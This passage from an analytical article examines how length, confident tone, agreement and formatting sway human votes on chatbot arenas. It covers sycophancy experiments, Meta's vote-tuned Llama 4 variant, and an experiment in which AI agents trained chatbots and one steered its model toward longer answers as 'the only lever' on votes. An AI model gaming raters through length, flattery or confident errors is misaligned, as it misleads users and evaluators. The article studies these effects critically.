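The crowd rated long answers with major errors 55 points above short correct ones, equivalent to winning about 58% of comparisons. Experts rated the short correct answers 137 points higher, a win rate of about 69%. The crowd also rated long answers with major errors slightly above accurate ones with poor grammar.

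The experts disliked short answers too. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 133 points among the experts and 121 among the crowd. The two groups differed much more over accuracy. Major errors lowered a long answer's rating by 270 points among the experts but only 66 among the crowd. The expert ratings are rough, because some kinds of answer appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons.

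Crowd workers seem to have mostly missed the errors, rather than noticed them and decided that they mattered less than detail. Wu and Aji tested this by also asking people to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy alone, the crowd gave short answers with major errors 955 points and short correct answers 963. If the workers did miss the errors, telling them to give accuracy more weight would not have helped.

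The penalty for short answers is harder to interpret, because cutting an answer from 100 words to 50 removes information and Wu and Aji's criteria included the level of detail, which invites a preference for longer answers. The crowd's penalty ranged from 72 to 121 points, while doubling an answer's length was worth 43 points in the worked example based on Arena's 2024 votes. Going from 50 words to 100 probably improves an answer more than going from 500 to 1,000, as the votes on Compar:IA also suggest.

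### An assertive or cautious tone

A confident tone can make errors harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and unsure, and collected baseline answers without these instructions. One group of crowd workers rated the answers' quality from 1 to 5, another marked the errors in them, and a third confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

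| Instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to the crowd | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers found errors in cautious answers at more than half the researchers' rate, but in assertive answers at less than a tenth of it. They missed errors despite instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

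Cautious answers also received the lowest quality ratings, while assertive ones scored slightly above the baseline. Tone was only one possible reason. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The table excludes refusals, but the remaining cautious answers also tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, one model under the cautious instruction replied that it didn't know much about that and explained ordinary gin instead, which a reader could mark down regardless of tone.

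The comparison of error rates is less open to this objection, because the researchers judged the same kinds of answer as the crowd. But their figures are approximate, because the 300 answers they checked covered five instructions (two of which changed the complexity of the language), or about 60 answers for each. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that their judgements were not strictly unbiased.

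Another of their tests suggests how tone might affect judgements of accuracy. They sometimes showed crowd workers an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. Such an answer is irrelevant, but its claims are no less true. The crowd workers still marked these answers as less factual, apparently because a poor overall impression influenced their judgement of the details. A confident tone could create a good impression and so make an answer seem more factual.

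Quality ratings also rose with length until answers began to repeat themselves, a turning point that style control's single length coefficient would miss.

### Agreeing with someone who is in the wrong

People tend to rate an AI's advice more highly when it takes their side, even if others think they behaved badly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested this with 1,604 participants. In one, 804 people read a dilemma based on Reddit posts in which users asked whether they were in the wrong and the forum decided that they were. The researchers randomly gave each participant an AI reply that either endorsed the behaviour or agreed with the forum, and asked them to respond as if they were the person in the dilemma.

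In the other experiment, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers set the chatbot to affirm users' actions either about as often as commercial models do or less often. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. In the live chats, the difference was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, with an uncertainty range of 0.27 to 0.66. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

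The advice participants preferred may have been bad for them. After the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other group did and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

The two kinds of reply in this experiment differed in their verdicts as well as their presentation. Cheng and colleagues therefore show that agreement can raise ratings, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from kind wording.

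But more flattery does not always please people. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,510 Americans to make a series of decisions, such as how much to invest or how much money to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and before making some of the decisions they talked to either an ordinary chatbot or one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their choice. The instruction raised the share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the participant's leaning from 62% to 77%.

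Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly lower, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment on five-point scales. Using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o raised the usefulness rating by 0.18.

The two studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that sided with the user to one much less inclined to do so. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already sycophantic chatbot to a more sycophantic one, and they suggest that current models may already offer about as much validation as users want. The subject probably matters too. Someone who feels guilty about a quarrel may want reassurance, while someone whose payment depends on a decision has a reason to value opposing arguments. The ordinary chatbot made participants' answers more accurate in tasks that had a correct answer.

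### Disagreeing more kindly

Psychologists use the term "conversational receptiveness" for showing someone that their view is taken seriously, even while disagreeing with it. A receptive reply acknowledges the other person's perspective, points out areas of agreement and softens its claims. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) tested how appealing such replies are while keeping the verdict the same.

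The researchers collected 100 replies to posts from the same Reddit forum, each telling the poster that they were in the wrong. People had written half of the replies and language models the other half. A model then rewrote each reply to be more receptive without changing its conclusion. The average length barely changed, rising by 6.5 words for the human replies and falling by 0.6 for the model-written ones. Each of 200 participants compared the original and rewritten replies to five posts.

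| Measure | Human-written originals | Model-written originals |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality (seven-point scale) | 1.50 | 0.13 |
| Which reply the asker would be more likely to listen to (−2 to +2) | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Which author the participant would rather ask for advice (−2 to +2) | 0.99 | 0.20 |

Positive numbers favour the receptive version. Participants preferred kinder wording even when the criticism was the same. Sympathy for the person who had asked does not explain this, because the gain for human-written replies was still 1.66 points among participants who thought that person was in the wrong.

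The gain was much smaller for model-written replies, probably because most of them were already receptive. Across all 100 replies, the more receptive the original was, the less participants preferred the rewrite. The rewriting may also have made the replies more fluent, especially those by Reddit users, so receptiveness may not explain the whole gain. The researchers used only replies that the rewriting had made considerably more receptive, so the gain might be smaller for an average reply.

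The ELEPHANT study found that preferred answers contained more emotional validation and indirect language. Isley and colleagues found that receptive rewrites of human replies scored higher on a combined measure that includes both features, although the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases. Raters who prefer such answers may therefore be favoring tactful disagreement as well as flattery.

When the researchers simply told Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash to be more receptive, both models' judgements became more favourable to the user. To keep the verdict fixed, the researchers had the models reach a judgement first and then reword it, and the judgements hardly changed. An experiment that only asks a model for a warmer answer may therefore test a more lenient one.

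### What carries over to arena voters

Arena voters ask their own questions, take part without pay and see both answers together. None of these experiments had all three features.

| Experiment | Question | How people judged |
|---|---|---|
| *JudgmentBench* | Set by the researchers | Chose between two documents |
| Wu and Aji | Set by the researchers | Chose between two answers |
| Hosking and colleagues | Set by the researchers | Rated each of two answers |
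| Cheng and colleagues, live chats | The participant's own conflict | Rated one chatbot |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Set by the researchers | Rated each chat separately |
| Isley and colleagues | A stranger's conflict | Rated and compared two replies |

The finding that people overlook factual errors probably applies to arena votes too. Workers paid a fixed amount per comparison have a reason to hurry that arena volunteers don't, but the researchers also encouraged care in ways that an arena does not. Wu and Aji made crowd workers wait 20 seconds before they could submit a choice, and Hosking and colleagues told the people marking errors to look facts up. Hosking and colleagues also found that overall ratings followed errors more closely when raters had just worked through a list of possible errors. Arena voters don't get such a list, but they should do better when they know the subject or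 can test the answer, for example by running code.

The preference for longer answers probably carries over to Arena as well, but the 66% estimate from *JudgmentBench* does not. Lawyers often have good reason to want a thorough document, while someone who asks why a radiator is cold at the top may want one sentence. Arena's prompts range between these extremes, so the share of the preference associated with length could be very different there.

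Of the experiments on agreement, the live chats by Cheng and colleagues come closest to an arena because participants had a personal stake in the subject. But each participant saw only one chatbot. An arena voter would see the flattering answer beside a more critical one, which might expose the flattery or make the criticism seem harsh. The effect can also occur only when the user says something the chatbot can agree with, and a request for a train timetable, for example, offers little to validate.

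Models write both answers on an arena, so the relevant gain from receptive wording is the 0.13 points for model-written replies. The 1.50-point gain mostly reflects how blunt Reddit users can be. Some models are still much more receptive than others, so wording could affect votes when two such models meet. These rating-scale gains cannot be converted into Arena points because they don't measure how often a voter would choose one answer over the other.

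None of the six experiments varied bold type, headings, lists or emoji alone, so they provide no check on the estimates of formatting effects drawn from vote records. The randomised trials that LMSYS proposed in 2024 could provide one, but in September 2026 Zilinskas and colleagues were still working with ordinary votes.

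## Models tuned to win votes

Developers also test what voters like, but not in controlled experiments. They change many things about a model at once and keep the version that scores best. A higher score shows that voters preferred the new version, but not which changes they liked.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Its launch announcement, which Willison quoted, credited an "experimental chat version" with an Arena score of 1,417, second only to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta released a different version to the public. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta had described the Arena version as optimised for conversation, and many people took its rank to be that of the public model.

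On April 8, Arena released more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also promised to add the public version and tighten its rules.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the released battles contain long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoji. The public version of Llama 4 wrote more concisely and without emoji, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. By April 12 it had entered the ranking in 32nd place.

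Models 30 places apart may differ only modestly in points. The Decoder cautioned that the gaps between models were often marginal, and noted that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same list. Still, the two versions show that tuning a model for conversation can move it far up the ranking.

Presentation alone may not have been responsible. The chat version may also have followed instructions better or refused fewer requests, and models lose many votes when they refuse. The public version may also have had problems. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed its uneven quality in the first days on services that were still fixing their implementations. The released battles can't test these explanations, because people voted in them before the public version was on Arena.

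Style control moved the experimental version from second place to fifth. It should have fallen further, close to the public version, if the two had differed only in length and markdown and style control had removed the whole effect of both. Tone may have helped keep it in fifth place, since Arena found that it also dropped when the regression included emoji and sentiment. Better content could explain the rest, as could an unusual style that the regression doesn't fully capture because it uses the same coefficients for hundreds of models.

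Length is a more likely cause of any stylistic advantage than emoji, although emoji got most of the attention. In Arena's regression that same month, length had by far the largest coefficient and emoji had almost no effect.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, takes the fall from 2nd to 32nd as a sign that voters may like long, emoji-filled answers. This assumes that the two versions differed mainly in style. He adds that people debugging a program will prefer whichever model helps them fix it fastest. That is plausible, and would explain why a model can do well on Arena without winning many loyal users.

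### Choosing among private variants

Arena publishes a score only for a model that its developer releases, so a developer could test many variants, release the one voters liked best and leave the other scores unpublished. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found 27 unreleased Meta models on Arena in March 2025, the month before Meta launched Llama 4, and ten unreleased Google models between January and March.

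Selecting the highest of several scores raises the expected result even if the variants are equally good. The table shows how far above the average the highest score is expected to be for two amounts of scatter, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

| Variants tested | Lead of the best, in standard deviations | Standard deviation of 6 points | Standard deviation of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
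| 2 | 0.56 | 3 points | 11 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9 points | 31 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 12 points | 40 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 13 points | 45 points |

When identical models each have 3,000 decisive votes, luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of roughly 6 points. A standard deviation of 20 would mean that voters prefer some of the variants to others.

The dispute over the size of the effect is largely about this scatter. Singh and colleagues report two different results from their simulation, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena replied that the simulation's scatter was arbitrary. It put the selection effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the effect shrinks to zero as new votes come in. The table gives 13 points for 50 variants that differ only by luck, so Arena's figure seems to measure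 only the effect of luck.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of an image-reading model, Aya-Vision-8B, to the live site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069. As Arena pointed out, this difference is well within chance, since the margins of error were about 20 points either way. Even so, four other models ranked between the two copies. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Each version had done slightly better than the other on some benchmarks, so a developer could reasonably have released either and would have used Arena's votes to choose.

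Fresh votes remove a lead that came from luck, but not one that comes from voters' taste. Arena says that any sizeable gain must come from real improvements to the model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. On an arena, though, an improvement is anything that makes voters choose the model more often. Suppose Meta's 27 variants had differed independently in style and substance, and that each of these two factors had varied their scores with a standard deviation of 15 points. The highest-scoring variant would then be expected to lead the average by about 42 points, half of them from style, even if nobody at Meta had aimed for longer or friendlier answers.

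To deal with luck, Arena planned to mark a released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, asked for the number of variants a developer had tried and all their scores. If that list also included each variant's average length and formatting, it would show whether developers' winning variants tend to be the wordiest.

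Both sides have a stake in the argument. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, and Arena sells evaluations to developers. Singh and colleagues say only some companies knew they could test many variants, while Arena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone.

Developers can also train on the prompts and votes they get from Arena. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of prompts from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. Arena objected that Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't directly measure human votes. Presentation could account for part of the gain, since Li and colleagues had raised a Llama model's score on Arena-Hard just by telling it to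 give more detail.

### Ten models and 1,291 votes

Companies rarely publish what they changed to please voters. *RSI Arena*, an experiment from October 2026, gives a better view because its organisers recorded the training and released the models. Ten AI systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each worked as an agent to turn a copy of the same NVIDIA base model into the best chatbot it could. The base model had learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant. Each agent had up to six days and 1,000 hours of GPU time, and chose the data and wrote the training code without human help. The agents knew that hidden benchmarks and human judges would assess the results.

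People then compared the ten chatbots blind, at a conference on language models in San Francisco and online. NVIDIA's own assistant, built from the same base model, took part as a reference. The organisers counted a vote only if the person had time to read both answers. They accepted 1,291 votes, of which 1,003 were decisive, and based the ratings on the 795 votes from battles without web search.

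The longer answer won 72% of the 999 decisive votes in which the lengths differed. Its win rate rose from 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer to 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. This is roughly the pattern that style control assumes, although raw win rates also reflect the models' strength.

Style control reduced the spread between the best and worst of the agents' models from 365 points to 208. The model trained by GPT-6 Astra lost 66 points and the NVIDIA reference lost 88, which left the two level at the top. The model trained by DeepSeek's agent gained 91 points but stayed last.

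Presentation probably does not explain all of the missing 157 points. The DeepSeek-trained model's median answer had only 61 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph, and a fifth of its answers had fewer than 150 characters. Visitors often asked for analysis, explanations or advice, so some of these replies must have left out necessary information. Style control probably also corrected for some votes that the model lost because of these omissions.

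The adjustment may also have been too weak in other cases. Models that wrote longer answers had higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.78 before style control and 0.72 after it. Perhaps the agents that trained better models also taught them to write more. But there were too few votes to measure the effect of length precisely. Its coefficient was 0.17, with a margin of error from −0.04 to 0.37. The coefficients for lists (0.29) and bold (0.22) were larger than on Arena in 2024.

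Style control also did not bring the ratings closer to the benchmarks. The organisers measured how much of the gap between the base model and the NVIDIA reference each model had closed on 12 benchmarks. This progress correlated at 0.73 with the raw ratings and 0.72 with the adjusted ones. Competition mathematics was an exception. The model trained by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 did best on one such test but came eighth of ten with voters. It reasoned at such length that it reached the length limit in 8.6% of its answers, and the site had to force a final answer.

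### What the agents did with the votes

In the second stage, each agent received records of its own model's battles, between 213 and 276 per model, and three more days of training. The records included both answers and the vote but no hint about what voters liked. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and changed its model's standing instructions and training examples to encourage longer answers. Another used a reward model to choose between versions of its model. By the agent's own measurement, the reward model agreed with the votes about as often as always picking the longer answer did.

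A second round of blind voting again included the NVIDIA reference. The next table shows each model's median answer length in the two stages and its distance in points from the reference.

| Agent that trained the model | Median tokens | Raw gap to reference | Adjusted gap to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 519 → 305 | −21 → −93 | +1 → +7 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 342 → 460 | −199 → −102 | −92 → −24 |
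| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61 → 508 | −386 → −81 | −207 → −35 |
| Grok 4.7 | 454 → 401 | −139 → −132 | −56 → −46 |
| GLM-5.3 | 523 → 414 | −118 → −133 | −70 → −61 |
| Step 5 Preview | 326 → 322 | −246 → −155 | −160 → −62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 358 → 382 | −215 → −167 | −113 → −68 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 335 → 322 | −190 → −191 | −69 → −83 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 269 → 375 | −269 → −214 | −156 → −96 |
| Kimi K3 | 394 → 468 | −220 → −205 | −112 → −125 |

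All five models whose answers grew longer gained relative to the reference in the raw ratings. Of the five whose answers grew shorter, three declined, two of them very slightly.

The DeepSeek-trained model changed most. Its answers became eight times as long, and it gained 305 raw points on the reference, of which 172 remained after style control. Those 172 points don't necessarily reflect greater ability, since the model's median benchmark gain was only 4 percentage points. Its score rose from 14.9% to 26.9% on programming problems but fell from 23.0% to 20.3% on graduate-level science questions. Most likely, the model could already produce much of the information visitors wanted and began to include more of it. Its longer answers would then have been more useful even though it had learned little new information.

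GPT-6 Astra's model shortened its median answer by about 40%. It stayed level with the reference in the adjusted rating, but in the raw ratings it fell from 21 points behind to 93 behind. In a short extra round, which included battles with web search, it lost 39 of 65 battles against the reference and won 18. Voters may well have penalised the shorter answers, with style control offsetting the penalty in the adjusted rating. GPT-6 Astra had trained the model on 76 answers it had rewritten to correct mistakes, and the adjusted rating suggests that this at least did not make the model worse.

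The model trained by Step 5 Preview is a better counterexample. It gained 98 adjusted points (91 raw), while its median answer stayed at about 325 tokens. If the gain is real, something other than typical length must have improved. But the median may not reflect changes in very short or very long answers. In the first stage, 24% of this model's answers had fewer than 150 characters, and replacing those with fuller ones would please voters without necessarily moving the median.

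The 98-point gain may not be real, though, because the published margins of error combine to roughly 130 points either way. The DeepSeek-trained model gained 172 points, give or take about 140, so that gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

Every gap in the table also depends on the rating of the same reference model, whose first-stage adjusted score of 1,094 could have been anywhere from 990 to 1,200. Eight of the ten models narrowed their adjusted gap, and the median narrowing across all ten was 28 points. If the first-stage votes had overrated the reference model by 28 points, half the models would have made no progress.

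*RSI Arena* also warns that the design doesn't isolate the effect of the votes, because the agents had extra training time as well. MiniMax's agent didn't train on its battles, and its model still gained 68 adjusted points, more than all but two of the others.

In the second stage, style control no longer narrowed the spread between the agents' best and worst models, which was 133 points in the raw ratings and 132 in the adjusted ones. By then, every model's median answer was between 305 and 508 tokens long. When every developer has learned what length voters prefer, style control has less to correct, even if voters care about length as much as before. Here they seem to have cared at least as much, since the second-stage length coefficient was 0.39.

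Benchmark scores changed little overall after the second round of training. Six of the ten models improved, and the median change across all ten was 2 percentage points. Models that gained more with voters didn't tend to gain more on the benchmarks, though with ten models only a strong relation would have stood out from chance. Presentation can affect benchmark scores too. The MiniMax-trained model lost 18 points of progress, largely because it stopped ending its answers in the format needed for automatic scoring. On one science test, 1,435 of its 1,584 answers lacked the required last line.

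### Reward models that vote

Since July 30, 2026, Arena can give a new model a score before people have voted on it, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). To produce these scores, called AutoEvals, Arena trains a reward model on millions of past votes. The new model then answers prompts from real battles, and the reward model compares each answer with another model's. Each comparison counts as a fractional vote, such as 0.7 for one side and 0.3 for the other. Arena combines these votes with human votes on other models to calculate the score, and updates it when enough people have voted on the new model.

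AutoEvals closely reproduces the live ranking. Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released later. The two rankings had a correlation above 0.98. When two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEvals picked the better one over 90% of the time.

Arena doesn't mention length or style control in its description of the method, but it says that it calculates scores from the reward model's votes using "the exact same Arena ranking methodology". Style control is the default for text, so the regression probably adjusts the artificial votes for length and markdown as it does the human ones. The high correlation can't confirm this, because raw and adjusted ratings can be just as closely correlated, as they were on Compar:IA after the formatting adjustment.

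The reward model itself appears to have no such correction. Arena trains it to predict which answers people chose, so if people favour long answers, it should learn to favour them too. Adjusting its votes afterwards works well only if length affects them about as much as it affects human votes. Suppose one standard deviation of extra length adds 0.20 to the log odds with human voters but 0.30 with the reward model. If the regression takes its length coefficient mainly from human votes, a model that always writes that much more than its rivals would still be rated 17 points too high until people had voted on it.

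A terse but accurate model might also get an unfair score. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that reward models predict less well when two qualities that usually occur together do not. If the better answers in Arena's past battles were mostly the longer ones, the reward model was trained on fewer examples in which the shorter answer was better. Arena could check this by reporting how well AutoEvals predict the scores of models whose answers are unusually brief or plain.

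AutoEvals also make it easier to select models by voters' taste. The reward model can rank a model in under an hour, and Arena suggests using it to shortlist models from a large pool before a live test. The best of 500 variants would on average be 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.0 for the best of 27. Live votes would later correct the finalists' scores for luck and the reward model's errors, but the finalists would keep any style that people like and the reward model scores highly.

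Arena (2026) trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev directly on 5 million of its own votes, together with explicit quality criteria, and the model rose to second place in the live image ranking.

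## Adjusted rankings checked against experts and benchmarks

If voters' preferences about presentation distort the rankings, style control should bring the rankings closer to measures that don't depend on those preferences, such as judgments by people who check the facts or scores on tests with known answers. Arena votes agree with both to some extent, but no one has shown that the adjusted rankings agree with them better than the raw ones do.

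### Experts judge the same battles

For a 2024 paper written before style control existed, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students, whom they call experts, rejudge a random sample of old battles. In these battles, GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models, had faced Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo, both much weaker. The experts saw the answers without the models' names and checked facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per battle. The paper mentions 160 battles, and its win rates are consistent with 160 for each pair of models.

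Voters and experts agreed in 73% to 83% of cases, which Chiang and colleagues took as evidence that the votes were of decent quality. But GPT-4 Turbo won most of these battles, so two people who usually picked it would often agree by chance. The last column below gives the agreement expected by chance, based on how often each judge picked GPT-4 Turbo and assuming that every judgement named a winner.

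| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Judges | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama 2 13B | Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama 2 13B | Both experts | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Both experts | 79.4% | 76% |

In the battles against Llama 2, the voters and the first expert both usually favoured GPT-4 Turbo, but beyond that, a vote was almost no help in predicting which answer the expert would choose. Agreement was clearly better than chance only between the voters and the second expert in the battles against GPT-3.5 Turbo, and between the two experts in those against Llama 2. With 160 battles, each agreement rate has a margin of error of five to seven points.

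The votes were a better guide to the models' ranking than to single verdicts. Voters and experts all put GPT-4 Turbo well ahead, though the experts favored it more strongly. Voters chose it over Llama 2 in 81% of battles, which corresponds to a lead of about 250 rating points, while the experts chose it in 87% and 89%, which correspond to leads of 330 and 370.

Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference between voters and experts to voters making mistakes and overlooking factual errors. Even random mistakes narrow the gap between two models' win rates. If the better model should win 88% of battles but voters pick the wrong answer in 8% of them, it wins only 82%. A preference for Llama 2's style could have had the same effect, and the agreement rates don't show whether voters' mistakes favoured the longer or better-formatted answer.

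The test also used pairs of models that are easy to rank. A ranking can place GPT-4 Turbo above Llama 2 despite considerable bias, but today's leading models are only a few points apart.

### Surge AI's 500 votes

Surge AI reached a much harsher verdict, disagreeing with 52% of the 500 Arena votes it analysed after Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. The company sells human evaluation, so it has a commercial interest in the quality of Arena's votes.

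Surge describes two of the 500 battles. In one, the winning answer equated a 9-inch round cake pan with a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. In the other, the winner misplaced a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. Voters missed both errors, just as crowd workers missed errors in Wu and Aji's experiments. But two examples can't show how common such votes are, and Surge doesn't explain how it chose the 500, who judged them or what criteria they used.

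Without those details, the 52% figure is hard to interpret. If all 500 votes were decisive and Surge's judges always picked a side, random voting would have produced about 50% disagreement. If the sample included ties, random voting would have produced more. Careful judges also disagree more often when the answers are equally good. Surge could have measured how often its own judges disagreed by having two of them assess the same battles, as Chiang and colleagues did.

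The figure can't mean that Arena's votes are mostly noise. If they were, the models' scores would be close together after millions of votes. But on November 22, 2026, the small model Granite 4.1 8B trailed Arena's leader by 222 points, a gap that predicts the leader will win 78% of their battles. A shared taste for style could still contribute to that gap.

Arena does have quality control, though Surge also writes that it has none. Chiang and colleagues describe a test that compares each user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. In a trial with 25 abnormal users and 25 normal ones, the test's stricter setting flagged 14 people, 13 of whom were abnormal. But the test catches people who vote differently from the crowd, so someone who always falls for the confident wrong answer would pass if most other voters do the same.

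LMArena's point that its volunteers are really interested doesn't resolve this objection either, because someone can care about cake pans and still not calculate their areas.

### Seven benchmarks

Benchmarks offer a larger check that doesn't depend on arena voters. Zilinskas and colleagues compared seven benchmarks with three versions of the Compar:IA ranking: the raw ranking, one adjusted for formatting, and one adjusted for formatting, length and language. They matched only identical model versions and left out SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, because just nine models matched.

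The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two rankings put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all features | Change from the formatting adjustment (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 | −0.079 to +0.054 |
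| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 | −0.063 to +0.035 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 | −0.223 to 0.000 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 | −0.485 to +0.097 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 | −0.367 to +0.209 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 | −0.149 to +0.073 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 | −0.314 to +0.199 |

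The raw ranking agrees fairly well with the broad index and with GPQA Diamond, so French voters tend to prefer models that also do well on tests. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, but the range for each change includes zero, with zero as the endpoint for FrontierMath. Seven drops out of seven would be unlikely by chance if the benchmarks were independent, but they test many of the same models, so a few changes in rank could lower several correlations at once.

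The raw and formatting-adjusted ratings give different favourites in only 5.3% of Compar:IA's battles, so a clear difference between them was unlikely. Style control also left the correlation with benchmarks almost unchanged on *RSI Arena*.

Even a clear fall in agreement with benchmarks after adjustment wouldn't prove that voters had good reasons to like formatting, because newer models tend to be both more capable and more heavily formatted. In Arena's published battles, the average answer grew from 563 tokens in the summer of 2024 to 995 in April to July 2025, and the average number of bold passages rose from 6 to 18 (Caoui, 2025, *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*). If voters reward bold type for no good reason, this bias would mainly help newer models, which also score higher on benchmarks, so it could make the raw ranking agree better with those benchmarks. Comparing only models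 released within a few months of one another would reduce this problem but leave very few models on most benchmarks.

Benchmarks also leave out qualities that voters may reasonably value, such as a clear explanation or a well-judged tone. An adjustment that removed credit for these qualities might not lower the ranking's correlation with a mathematics test.

Zilinskas and colleagues also compared the French rankings with Arena's. Adjusting for formatting raised the correlation in all four comparisons, including from 0.792 to 0.800 against Arena's raw overall ranking and from 0.701 to 0.773 against its adjusted French ranking. These increases could also be due to chance. Arena's French rankings are uncertain too. In the unadjusted version of December 21, 2025, the leading model had only 179 votes and could have belonged anywhere from 1st to 38th place.

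Agreement between two arenas is weaker evidence than agreement with a benchmark, because voters on both sites may share tastes. Two rankings with similar adjustments may also agree more closely because the adjustments removed the effects of the same features from both.

### When the new order looks right

Style control put GPT-5.3 at the top of Compar:IA's live ranking on July 27, 2026, an expected result that can seem to validate the method. Zilinskas and colleagues also recorded the positions of three Google models that day, and those are harder to explain.

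| Model | Raw rank | Adjusted rank | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 | – |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 | 140.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 | 154.9 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scores well above Gemini 2.5 Flash on the Epoch index, but it ranked ten places below it in the raw ranking and fifteen below in the adjusted one. It was also still below Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a lighter model of the same generation. Someone who looked at the Google models first might conclude that style control made the ranking worse.

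Choosing examples by how sensible they look only tests whether the ranking matches earlier opinions, some of which may come from other arenas. The benchmark comparison doesn't resolve the most striking cases either, because the Epoch match includes neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium 2508.

### Ability and taste in an economic model

Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, instead included benchmarks in his analysis of the votes, to estimate how much voters value a model's capability and how much they value the way it writes. Economists use similar methods to work out what buyers will pay for a car's engine and for its colour. His preliminary draft uses Arena battles in English from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025.

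In Caoui's model, each answer has a value, or utility, for the voter:

$$U = \beta \cdot x_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \cdot x_{\text{model}} + \xi + \varepsilon$$

x<sub>answer</sub> stands for the answer's length, formatting, readability and tone, and x<sub>model</sub> for the chatbot's benchmark scores, whether it reasons before answering and how much text it can take in. The weights β and λ measure voters' tastes and can vary by voter and prompt. The term ξ covers anything else about the chatbot that voters like, and ε is random variation. Voters choose the answer with the higher utility, or "both are bad" if neither is good enough. The statistical model leaves out ties.

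Excluding its random part, the difference in utility between two answers equals the log odds that one beats the other, so the estimates can be converted to points as in the Bradley-Terry model. The table gives the estimates for a voter with average tastes, along with the standard deviation of tastes across voters.

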